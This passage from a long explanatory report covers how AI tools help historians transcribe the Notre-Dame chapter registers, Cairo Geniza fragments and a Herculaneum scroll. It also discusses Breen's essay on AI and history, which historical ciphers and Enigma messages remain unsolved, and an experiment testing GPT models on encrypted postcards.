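The source of the shelfmarks could affect the account of how MVUEH was broken. Weierud announced in July that the newly found collections included messages in plain German as well as encrypted ones. If Astra had found a readable copy of MVUEH in those collections, it would have had much less codebreaking to do. Nothing in the published log entry suggests that it did, and Astra wrote in the entry that it had not seen the relevant scans.

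Michael Donnelly, a reader of Schneier's blog, asked there why nobody could work out where the references came from, since he expected the logs to show it. Weierud replied that only Leffen had all the logs. He thought it "doubtful" that the files had been important to the break. He added that Astra might have registered with the archives for a researcher's account, but he wasn't sure the archives let chatbots have one.

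## What does AI change for historians who work in archives?

Encrypted messages are a tiny part of what archives hold. Most of the rest is in ordinary language, and much of it goes unread because there is so much of it and the handwriting is hard to read. The AFP story on the ciphers also described three projects that use AI on unencrypted texts: the medieval minutes of Notre-Dame in Paris, a vast collection of Hebrew manuscripts, and the burnt scrolls of Herculaneum. All three started before the autumn of 2026 and use software that specialists trained for the purpose, so the models that solved the ciphers contributed little to them.

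### The minutes of Notre-Dame

In the Middle Ages, the 51 canons of Notre-Dame in Paris met three times a week to settle all practical and financial matters concerning the cathedral, its property and the people living in its precinct, according to *Notre-Dame de Paris and its cloister*, a project description from the French research agency ANR. Notaries recorded the decisions, and 26 of their registers survive, dating from 1326 to 1504. No historian had studied them comprehensively. Julie Claustre's project, e-NDP, set out to turn all 14,600 pages into searchable text.

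Claustre, Smith and colleagues explain in *The e-NDP project* that twelve historians and palaeographers (specialists in old handwriting) first transcribed 512 pages in 2021 and 2022 to train the model. It had to read the handwriting of at least eighteen main notaries and write out their abbreviations in full, for instance turning *dñi* into *domini*.

The École nationale des chartes, a Paris school for archivists and historians, published the test results in *e-NDP_HTR_benchmark*. The first version of the model, trained mostly on other medieval manuscripts, got 35 percent of the characters wrong. Training on several more batches of Notre-Dame pages reduced the error rate to 9.7 percent. A version trained only on Notre-Dame pages did worse than one trained on the other manuscripts as well.

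The Straits Times reports that the project correctly recognizes between 88 and 94 percent of characters. At that rate, a page of 2,000 characters would have between 120 and 240 errors. If the errors were independent, a five-letter word would be entirely correct between 53 percent (0.88⁵) and 73 percent (0.94⁵) of the time. A ten-letter word such as *mandavimus*, "we have ordered", would be entirely correct between 28 and 54 percent of the time.

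In the school's test, 9.7 percent of characters and about 28 percent of words were wrong. If the character errors were independent, only about 60 percent of five-letter words would be correct, but about 72 percent of all words were. Short words like *et* account for some of the difference. Errors also tend to bunch together, so one badly written name might have four wrong letters while the words around it have none. At that rate, roughly 90 of the 320 or so words on an average page of the registers would be wrong.

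Two of the project's researchers, Torres Aguilar and Jolivet, describe the usual mistakes in *Handwritten Text Recognition for Documentary Medieval Manuscripts*. The letters i, n, m and u are all made of the same short vertical stroke. A medieval scribe would write *mandavimus* with a u in place of the v, which puts eight nearly identical strokes in a row. Abbreviations can be worse because the right reading may depend on grammar. *Par.* could be *Paris*, *Parisiensis* or *Parisiense*.

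### What a historian can do with imperfect text

Torres Aguilar and Jolivet cite earlier research that puts the threshold for legible text and good search results at 85 to 90 percent accuracy. The Notre-Dame text is at or above that level, and anyone can explore all 26 registers online through e-NDP.

Suppose the registers mention a mason twenty times. If 72 percent of words are right, a search for his name should find about fourteen of them. That is enough to learn that he worked for the cathedral and roughly when. The historian can then look through the images from those years for the other six.

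The search could also find nothing. Torres Aguilar and Jolivet point out that their model can't consider several interpretations of the same written form and looks for a single rule for expanding it. If it expands the mason's name wrongly, it may repeat the mistake in all twenty places. A historian can therefore trust a search that finds something much more than one that finds nothing.

Word counts have a similar weakness, because the model probably reads some notaries' handwriting better than others'. A word might seem to become more common in the 1440s only because a notary with clearer handwriting took over. A large change over many decades and several notaries is more reliable evidence than a small one between two registers.

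A historian still has to read the passage before relying on what it says. In Latin, *solvit* means "he pays" or "he paid", and *solvet* means "he will pay". A search for the payer's name finds the entry with either spelling, but the historian needs the correct one to know whether the money had changed hands.

Codebreakers have an advantage here, because a wrong value in a key usually garbles the text in several places, which makes the error noticeable. A misread letter in a register affects only one word and may still leave valid Latin, so the only reliable way to catch it is to check the image.

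### "Not just a time-saver"

Claustre told AFP that transcribing the registers by hand would take "several decades". That is consistent with the project's figures, which show that the full set is more than 28 times as long as the sample that twelve people transcribed over parts of two years. At one such sample a year, they would have finished around 2050.

But she also said that "it's not just a time-saver", because automation makes new kinds of inquiry possible. Anyone who could read the script could already have gone through the registers looking for, say, every reference to roof repairs, but it would have been rash to spend years on that without knowing whether there was anything to find. With searchable text, a historian can try the question in an afternoon and drop it if it leads nowhere. The best reason to accept her claim seems to be that this affects which questions historians ask.

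AFP reports that the project has revealed information about the cathedral's daily life, building work, staff and care of abandoned children. It gives no details about the children, though the canons also had authority over the Hôtel-Dieu, the kingdom's main hospital. The programme for the project's May 2024 conference, printed by Université Paris Cité (2024), lists talks on Jean James, the chapter's master builder from 1431 to 1456, on the men and women in its service, and on its serfs at Rozay. Claustre and a colleague were to present experiments with the vocabulary of all the registers.

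The talk on vocabulary depended on a transcription of everything. A patient historian could have read the registers for Jean James's 25 years, so the software's contribution to the talk on him is harder to judge. Another talk's title was a question about whether mapping the canons' houses in the fifteenth century was impossible, so some questions apparently stayed difficult even with the text available.

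### Ten million Hebrew pages

Daniel Stoekl Ben Ezra's project, MiDRASH, is much larger. It is a six-year plan to analyse medieval Hebrew manuscripts from collections around the world, using digital images held by the National Library of Israel. "No human being could process such a quantity" of data, he told AFP.

Ten million pages is the project's goal, and it is unclear how many it has finished. Late in 2025, Israel365 News' *AI Unlocks 1,000 Years of Jewish History Hidden in Cairo’s Sacred Archives* reported plans to process ten million further images "in the coming months". The project started with the Cairo Geniza, hundreds of thousands of fragments from a synagogue storeroom. Jewish law forbids throwing away worn-out sacred writings, so the community stored them there, along with many other documents, for about a thousand years. Only about a tenth of the fragments had been transcribed,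 according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The project has since published an automatic transcription of all the Geniza images that the library held at the time. JNS's *AI unlocks Cairo Genizah’s hidden world* quotes Stoekl Ben Ezra as saying that a single query could now put "the entire known Geniza immediately in front of you". He, Bambaci and colleagues are more cautious in the notes to the dataset, *MiDRASH Automatic Transcriptions of the Cairo Geniza Fragments*. They call the result "very preliminary and imperfect" and say they released it because scholars could already use it.

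The software has known faults. It mostly ignored vertical writing. When a page had three or four blocks of text side by side, it often transcribed only the outer ones, and it sometimes put blocks in the wrong order. It also reads Arabic script less well than Hebrew script.

These faults matter because they affect some texts more than others. Text written sideways in the margin of a letter is less likely to turn up in a search than the main text. A historian of Jewish religious writing will get more from the transcription than one who studies Arabic legal documents from the same storeroom. Researchers who have read the notes can allow for this, but no reminder appears when they search.

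Software can correct some transcription mistakes. *Systematic Textual Availability of Manuscripts* (2025) describes a method that uses language models for medieval Hebrew and draws on passages that scribes copied in more than one manuscript. When a garbled line resembles a passage in another manuscript, that copy can suggest a better reading. In initial results, readings proposed this way raised word accuracy by 10 percent. Adapting a model to the first few pages of each manuscript improved character accuracy by 18 percent.

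The method is more useful for a prayer or a commentary that survives in many copies than for a merchant's private letter, which has no other copy. If a scribe departed from the usual wording on purpose, the software might also "correct" the difference that a historian wanted to find.

Stoekl Ben Ezra compares the databases to a "huge Facebook of the past" that could reveal links between people, places and ideas. A person might appear in a letter in one library and a contract in another, and a reader would be unlikely to see both. An imperfect transcription may be good enough for this purpose, since it only has to bring the two documents to a scholar's attention.

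### The first complete scroll

The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD carbonised the library of a villa at Herculaneum. Hundreds of its papyrus scrolls are still rolled up, and opening one by hand can destroy it. On 25 June 2026 the Vesuvius Challenge, an open competition and research project, announced that it had read one from end to end without opening it. The scroll, PHerc. 1667, is a treatise on ethics, probably by a Stoic.

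The team scanned the scroll with powerful X-rays at a laboratory in Grenoble. Software traced the rolled-up sheet through the scan, and people corrected the tracing where it strayed to the wrong layer. The software then flattened the sheet into an image. The ink was hard to distinguish because it is mostly carbon, like the burnt papyrus under it, so the researchers trained a model to detect its faint traces. Papyrologists then read the letters.

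"Complete" here refers only to the part of the scroll that survives. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026), earlier attempts to open the scroll had destroyed its outer layers, and the remaining core is about 8 centimetres high, down from 19 to 24 originally. The team read the lower parts of some 22 columns. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, report up to twelve lines in each column. They examined all 860 square centimetres of surviving writing surface but could not securely decipher the ink on 33 of them.

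Federica Nicolardi, who leads the papyrologists, said in a University of Kentucky article that "we can follow sustained arguments across multiple columns". That is a great advance on reading isolated words, though readers lose their place in the argument at the foot of each column because the top of the next is missing. One passage translates as "we will inquire into something, but we will not grasp it".

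The team took more care than most to keep the AI from inventing text. The ink model processes only tiny areas, and its makers did not train it on letters or words, so it can't fill in a Greek word based on what would make sense, as a language model might. Nine papyrologists transcribed and cross-checked the text, marking doubtful letters with dots and putting their own restorations in brackets.

One remaining weakness is that the model's later training used some of its own earlier results from the closed scrolls, after people had selected them. If they accepted a false stroke, the next version could learn to find more like it. In a different scroll, PHerc. Paris 4, a sharper scan made the ink directly visible, and the letters matched the text that an earlier model had recovered in 2023. This is good evidence for the approach, but it doesn't confirm the individual readings in PHerc. 1667.

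The 22 partial columns are a tiny share of what the scrolls may contain. Angelotti and colleagues estimate that the 179 best-preserved unopened scrolls hold 21,000 to 36,000 columns, and no other source preserves any of the works identified so far. *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* reports that the team unwrapped about 140 columns of PHerc. Paris 4 the night before the announcement. AI helped historians read the Notre-Dame registers faster, but no earlier method could read these scrolls without damaging the papyrus.

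### Breen's trials

Benjamin Breen's essay of September 2026 is about something else: whether general-purpose models can answer historians' questions as well as transcribe their documents.

Breen looks for clear problems with digital data and answers that someone can prove or disprove. The problems should also suit the models' unusual strengths, such as working across many languages. He concludes that only a fairly narrow range of historical problems meets these criteria. Codebreaking is the obvious example, and tracing a text through translations and adaptations is another. Breen had a small success with the second when GPT-6 Astra identified a French alchemical text as the source of a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. He thinks nobody had noticed this before.

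A specialist can check the identification by comparing the two passages. It is harder to be sure the identification is new, which is perhaps why Breen wrote that it "seems" to be.

He also gave Astra *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee believed to be a divine revelation in the language of angels. Dee wrote it down with the help of Edward Kelley, who claimed to receive the text. Astra concluded that the book is almost entirely nonsense syllables, not code. It compared the repetition in the text with Dee's diary and found that Kelley repeated himself more after a certain date, as if he were getting lazy.

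Breen found the verdict plausible because he already regarded Kelley as a charlatan. But the verdict doesn't meet his own most important condition. Failing to find a readable plaintext doesn't prove that a text isn't in cipher. The growing repetition is consistent with an inventor getting tired, though a genuine text might also become more formulaic as it went on. The diary makes Astra's explanation more interesting than a mere failure to decipher the book, and a historian of Dee could take it further.

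Breen expects AI to help most in a different way, by connecting findings that specialists have published in separate fields. Using MVUEH as his example, he argues that the main breakthrough was noticing all the available information and had little to do with the codebreaking itself. He cites the archive files in Astra's notes. He overstates his case, because Weierud has doubts about those files and Astra still had to find the key. But the link with SIPVX, which supplied the place name, supports a weaker version of his argument.

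### Who should pay?

The title of Breen's essay says that AI labs "need to start funding historical research", which goes slightly further than the call for collaboration in his text.

Public money has paid for much of the groundwork so far. The French research agency gave e-NDP 467,505 euros, or about 32 euros per page of the registers, though the grant also covered work on the cathedral's library and a map of its precinct. MiDRASH has ten million euros from the European Research Council, or about one euro per page it hopes to transcribe. These projects produce the digital, accessible data that Breen says the models need, so a lab could help historians by paying for more scanning and transcription.

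Labs might prefer to fund work on puzzles such as ciphers, because a solution is easy to announce and check. Vals AI chose a cipher to test a model for this reason. Nobody can prove an account of how Notre-Dame's canons treated abandoned children right or wrong in the same way. If labs picked the problems, history with clear answers would probably get more than its share of the funding. Involving historians and funding agencies, as Breen wants, would partly guard against this.

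### Reasons for caution

Breen notes that the models often search in ways that experts find hard to trace. This is tolerable in codebreaking because anyone can test the key, but it is more serious in a history book, where a footnote has to lead the reader to a particular document.

Láng's worry about a flood of supposed solutions also applies to transcriptions. Experts can test a bad solution and dismiss it, but errors in a searchable archive are harder to catch because right and wrong words are mixed on every page. According to the Taipei Times, researchers in the Hebrew project review transcriptions from the more difficult manuscripts.

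That review depends on people who can read the manuscripts, and it is not obvious how new readers will learn to do it. Palaeographers traditionally learned by working through page after page, and students who can search a transcription have less reason to do so. The projects still need this skill. Torres Aguilar and Jolivet found that just ten correctly transcribed pages could noticeably improve a model's results on an unfamiliar manuscript, but someone has to transcribe those pages. When MiDRASH presented its results, scholars, students and volunteers were taking part in a four-day "Transcribe-a-thon", according to Washington Jewish Week's *AI Unlocks Cairo Genizah's Hidden World*. Correcting a machine's text may be a decent way to learn, though it gives less practice than transcribing from scratch.

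Documents that nobody has scanned are at a greater disadvantage than before. Bourdeau gave up on the Marmont letter because he couldn't find an image of it, and a historian with a deadline might make the same choice about a whole archive. Access can also differ within a single collection. The Notre-Dame chapter's records fill 170 volumes and continue until 1790, but e-NDP transcribed only the 26 medieval registers. A student can search the chapter's minutes from 1450 at home but has to read those from 1750 page by page.

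## What is left for human codebreakers?

"There remain some tough problems," Tomokiyo told AFP in October 2026, in a story run by The Straits Times. He thought they could stay unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to work with. Neither people nor AI has solved these ciphers so far. Most of the other work left for people comes before or after the solving: finding documents, checking solutions, and working out what a letter meant to its writer.

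### Which ciphers were still unsolved?

AFP's story doesn't name the tough problems, but Tomokiyo's posts from earlier in the year suggest what he means by relevant data. Two of the three Charles V ciphers he asked readers about in April come from a volume in the French national library that also contains an unsolved memoir in Italian, written in Madrid in 1528. Tomokiyo wrote on Cryptiana that its symbols looked like those in a cipher Charles V used with the admiral Andrea Doria in 1537, but the numbers attached to them did not fit. Somebody may have deciphered the memoir since then. If not, it could be a long time before another document in the same cipher turns up to help.

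Schmeh's Top 50 is a poor guide to which ciphers remain unsolved, because the published list keeps some that people have since solved. The Koehler messages, the bottle message and very probably Urquhart's two poems no longer belong on it, but the Voynich Manuscript does. prinz counted the manuscript as unsolved on 17 September, and the solutions reported in the following weeks included no accepted reading of it.

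The press published two different totals for unbroken Enigma messages. Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026), a French report of 23 September, gave twelve. Four days later, Begeek's *Enigma* (2026) gave seven, the figure that Syzov attributed to Weierud. Kurfürst wrote only of a handful.

The figure of twelve may come from subtracting MVUEH and FMNGI from the fourteen unbroken Army messages from 1941 that Weierud and his colleagues had listed in late July. Weierud's figure of seven is harder to explain. His website, CryptoCellar, has several lists of unbroken messages with different dates, and according to the site, its main page is not entirely up to date on which ones people have broken.

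One of the lists, Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages*, covers 29 messages that Weierud's group failed to break in 2003 and 2004. By 1 August 2026 the group had marked all but five as broken. MVUEH was never on this list, so five can't be the total.

The oldest of the five dates from 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union. It has 52 letters, not counting the five that only identify it. Another, from 28 June, has two letters missing from the transcription. The other three are from 30 September, and the compilers are "not quite sure" that they are Enigma messages, so the number of unbroken Enigma messages depends on whether these three are included. Seven is probably the better figure for late September, since it is said to come from Weierud, but it may not be exact.

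### Why they are hard

Crypto Cellar Research says the failures of 2003 and 2004 were probably due to unfavourable plaintext, awkward plug connections and, for some messages, too little text.

Enigma has about 159 quintillion daily keys. As a rough calculation, if each additional letter leaves only one in nine of the remaining wrong keys producing plausible German, fewer than one wrong key should be left after about 22 letters, because 9²² is larger than the number of keys. The shortest message on the July list had 25 letters, which leaves very little margin for a misread letter, or for names and abbreviations that don't look much like ordinary German.

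The calculation also assumes that somebody can try every key. At a billion keys a second, that would take about 5,000 years. Solvers therefore usually need outside information about what a message might contain, which may not be available for a short message with no known connection to any other. Tomokiyo suspected on Cryptiana that the Danzay paragraph was too short as well, and Ryabov could read it only with the help of another letter.

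Sometimes codebreakers need a better copy of the message. Weierud's group had failed for more than twenty years to read an Enigma message of 28 August 1941. In July 2026 another radio station's copy turned up among the newly found papers in the German federal archives, and codebreakers read the message on 14 July. It reports that supply columns have set off by way of Staraya Russa, a town in north-western Russia. According to Crypto Cellar Research, the ciphertext of the old copy was so different that it could not be deciphered into readable text. A stronger model working only from that copy could have tried the correct key and rejected it.

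When context has been lost, a solver may not know what kind of problem they face. When Tomokiyo described Armstrong's 1808 letter to Madison on Cryptiana in October 2025, he asked whether the graphic symbols scattered among its numbers were shorthand or a substitution cipher. The people who wrote and received the letter presumably knew, but a solver has to work it out from the few places where the symbols occur.

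An unknown language is a more fundamental problem. When Astra worked on the Marmont letter, its program measured its progress by how closely the text resembled French. If nobody knows what language a text is in, there is nothing to compare the output with. The Voynich Manuscript has this problem, and people still disagree about whether it contains a language at all.

The BBC's report on AI and historical ciphers, which Hiru News reprinted, suggests that AI tools will also help with the Phaistos Disc, a stamped clay disc from Crete, and Linear A, from the same island. Both were undeciphered when the report appeared. The report calls Linear A an "early Greek language", but it is a script, and nobody has identified the language it records. Neither the disc nor Linear A is known to be a cipher. Their writers probably expected other people to read them, and the knowledge needed to read them died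 out. The disc has only about 240 signs, and there is no other substantial text in its script on which to test a proposed reading.

Even when the language is known, too few people may be able to judge the result. At HistoCrypt 2026, Palma and Helm (2026), in *A Medieval Czech Penitential Prayer Behind the Cryptographic Enigma of Santa Maria La Nova?*, proposed a reading of a puzzling text from a church in Naples. They used a codebreaking program to get a string of letters and a language model to help divide it into words. They think the text is a medieval Czech prayer, but say that a definitive solution needs philologists and cryptologists who know Czech and related languages. A solver has some freedom in dividing an unbroken string into words, and only someone who knows medieval Czech well can tell whether the prayer is real or an accident.

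The ciphers that AI solved in the autumn were chosen partly because their solutions were easy to check. Jaff, who had steered Claude away from ambiguous ciphers, wrote on the Vals AI website that he suspected many unsolved historical ciphers "aren't quickly verifiable". If other solvers chose the same way, ciphers whose solutions are hard to prove correct will be overrepresented among those that remain. The autumn's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the rest will be solved.

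### How people and machines shared the work before September

The BBC report on the work of the Descrypt project, an international group that includes Megyesi and Waldispühl, appeared before the autumn's solutions. Readers were discussing it by 7 June under Schneier on Security's *AI used to decrypt medieval ciphers* (2026).

To decipher von Wandersleben's letter of 1637, Waldispühl and her colleagues uploaded images of it to Transkribus, an online transcription platform, whose software found the blocks and lines of text and then read them character by character. The letter was fairly easy to transcribe because the writer had used neat numbers separated by dots and left part of the text in ordinary German. The researchers corrected the transcription by hand, then looked for the key by trial and error. "It was very much back and forth between the machine and the human validator," Waldispühl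 told the BBC.

Unfamiliar symbols slowed the work. Pierrot said she typically needed a day to transcribe a two-page letter written in them. She and her colleagues took six months to recover the key to their letter from Charles V.

The Descrypt researchers were also building a chatbot to both transcribe and decipher texts. They tested it on the Borg cipher, a 408-page book of remedies in the Vatican library. According to Hiru News, the chatbot read a 500-symbol extract in a little over 29 minutes, translated it into English and explained why the solution was plausible. It also handled two other ciphers. But the team had already solved all three, and the Borg cipher uses simple substitution.

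Megyesi's experiment in converting images directly to plaintext had a similar limitation. The team trained the software on lines from the Copiale cipher, the manuscript of an eighteenth-century German secret society, paired with their German plaintext. It could then read other lines in the same manuscript. Nobody has such pairs for an unsolved cipher, so this version probably could not have read one.

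### The postcard experiment

General-purpose models already did more of the work in one experiment, but they still needed a lot of help. For *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, Antal, Pavuk and Zajac tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, on encrypted postcards from an online collection of 988, mostly from the early twentieth century. They sorted 1,010 images by type and found that 836 used substitution, usually with one symbol for each letter. They chose five typical cards, asked the models to transcribe them, and tried to have the substitution ciphers among them deciphered where the transcription was good enough.

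| Postcard | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in place of letters | Many transcription errors; a few words right | Read the message with a few small mistakes |
| Pigpen, which replaces letters with pieces of a grid | Wrong symbols, even with detailed instructions | Nearly correct transcription after hints; read the message once it had the key |
| Mixture of letters, numbers and symbols | No usable transcription | Partial transcription; five words right |
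| Ordinary letters written in columns | Most columns right, but not the rotated ones | Almost perfect transcription |
| Stretched lettering | Failed | Correct only after extra help with the image |

GPT-5.2's success with the number card is the most encouraging result. It worked out the cipher and the key, and corrected most of its own transcription errors while deciphering. On the card with mixed symbols, it confused 4 with 7 and 3 with 9, but the five words it got right were enough for a person to finish the message by hand.

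GPT-5.2 detected that the Pigpen card was upside down only after the researchers told it to check. It read the message when they gave it a picture of the key. In another attempt, it found the right key on a puzzle website, but only after they asked it to look for a different key. It failed when they told it to recover the key without such help. Antal and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 could not solve a Pigpen cipher with a randomly arranged grid, which is no harder than any other simple substitution.

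The stretched lettering is a better warning for users of these tools, because GPT-5.2 gave a partly wrong transcription of it with very high confidence. The error would have stood if the researchers had not doubted that first answer. They noticed that the model had produced a corrected image while working, fed that image back to it, and got the right text.

Five cards are too few to establish a success rate, and the researchers didn't claim one. They also noted that the models might have seen the postcards in training, although most of the cards had no published transcription or solution. The tests were also slow. The first prompt for the Pigpen card took up to 25 minutes, and later ones often took half an hour or more.

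These results date from early 2026, and the autumn's models are much stronger. GPT-5.2 could not recover the key to an ordinary Pigpen cipher. By September, Astra had read the much harder Marmont letter from a blurry plate. The postcard failures are a useful measure of AI's progress but weak evidence of its current limits.

### Which tasks have the models taken over?

Solving has changed most, and the codebreaker who told Tomokiyo "I feel useless" probably had that task in mind. For the Marmont letter, transcription changed too. The News International points out that the model both transcribed the letter and broke its cipher, which normally takes different specialists. Waldispühl's back and forth still happened, but mostly between Astra and its own software.

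Peter Stokes, who co-directs the manuscript transcription platform eScriptorium, said in his HistoCrypt abstract that transcription was "by no means" a solved problem. Some of the difficulties he listed have little to do with accuracy. Scholars have to decide which differences between marks count as different signs, and one standard may not suit everyone. Astra had to make such decisions when it merged variant signs in the Marmont letter. The right choices for reading the letter were those that produced good French throughout, but a historian of handwriting might want to keep the variants separate.

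Models have taken over part of the search for documents. Astra found Tant's table online. It also found the references for the archive volumes that Weierud had spent weeks researching, but not the scans.

Codebreakers found the letters of Mary, Queen of Scots, under the wrong label in a French library's digital archive, according to The Star's *Codebreakers find, decipher lost letters of Mary, Queen of Scots* (2023). A model could plausibly make a find like that today, since the images were already online and it could search thousands of them. It would have much more trouble with a box of unscanned papers, because somebody has to open the box, and an archivist who knows the collection may be the only person who can suggest which one. The Descrypt researchers have been searching old archives for encrypted texts to add to their database, and better solving software makes that work more valuable.

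The picture is more mixed when it comes to judging whether a reading fits its period. Church needed to learn very little about the Napoleonic Wars, and current models know far more French, Spanish and old German than most hobbyists. In April, Tomokiyo still wanted "someone versed in Spanish" to look at Lasry's solutions to the Charles V letters. A hobbyist would now probably ask a model first, though a specialist could still catch a phrase that looks fine in modern Spanish but would have been odd in 1527.

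Even a fully deciphered message can leave small questions open. The website about the July 1941 Enigma message, *MVUEH*, describes the name Waschbusch as a tentative reading and the restored spelling and punctuation as editorial. These choices hardly affect the message, which is a request for directions, but a doubtful name in a treaty or an accusation could matter a great deal.

The larger judgement is whether to believe the letter. Von Wandersleben told the Swedish chancellor that he had been forced to retreat after learning of a conspiracy among his allies. He may have been telling the truth or looking for an excuse. Deciphering the letter doesn't settle this, because people can lie in cipher as easily as in plain German. A historian would compare the letter with other accounts of the campaign. A model can help with the comparison, but its conclusion can't be checked mechanically, as a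 key can.

That difference also affects validation. A program can test a published key, so codebreakers are more useful for comparing the transcription with the page, judging any exceptions the solver has allowed, and finding out whether somebody had already read the message. The Descrypt chatbot's explanations may help them, but GPT-5.2's confident mistake is a good reason not to let a model judge its own answer alone. If Láng is right about the number of bad solutions, validation will grow faster than codebreakers' other tasks, though it may be the one hobbyists enjoy least.

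Writing the history of secret communication has changed least so far. The HistoCrypt programme had as many papers on the history of cryptology as on AI. One of them, listed in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology*, is about the Dutch diplomatic service's use of Sittler codebooks for more than fifty years. Breaking a Dutch telegram would show a historian what one diplomat wrote, but not why the service kept using the same kind of codebook for so long. The autumn's solutions have also given historians of cryptology new material, including the logs of how Astra broke MVUEH.
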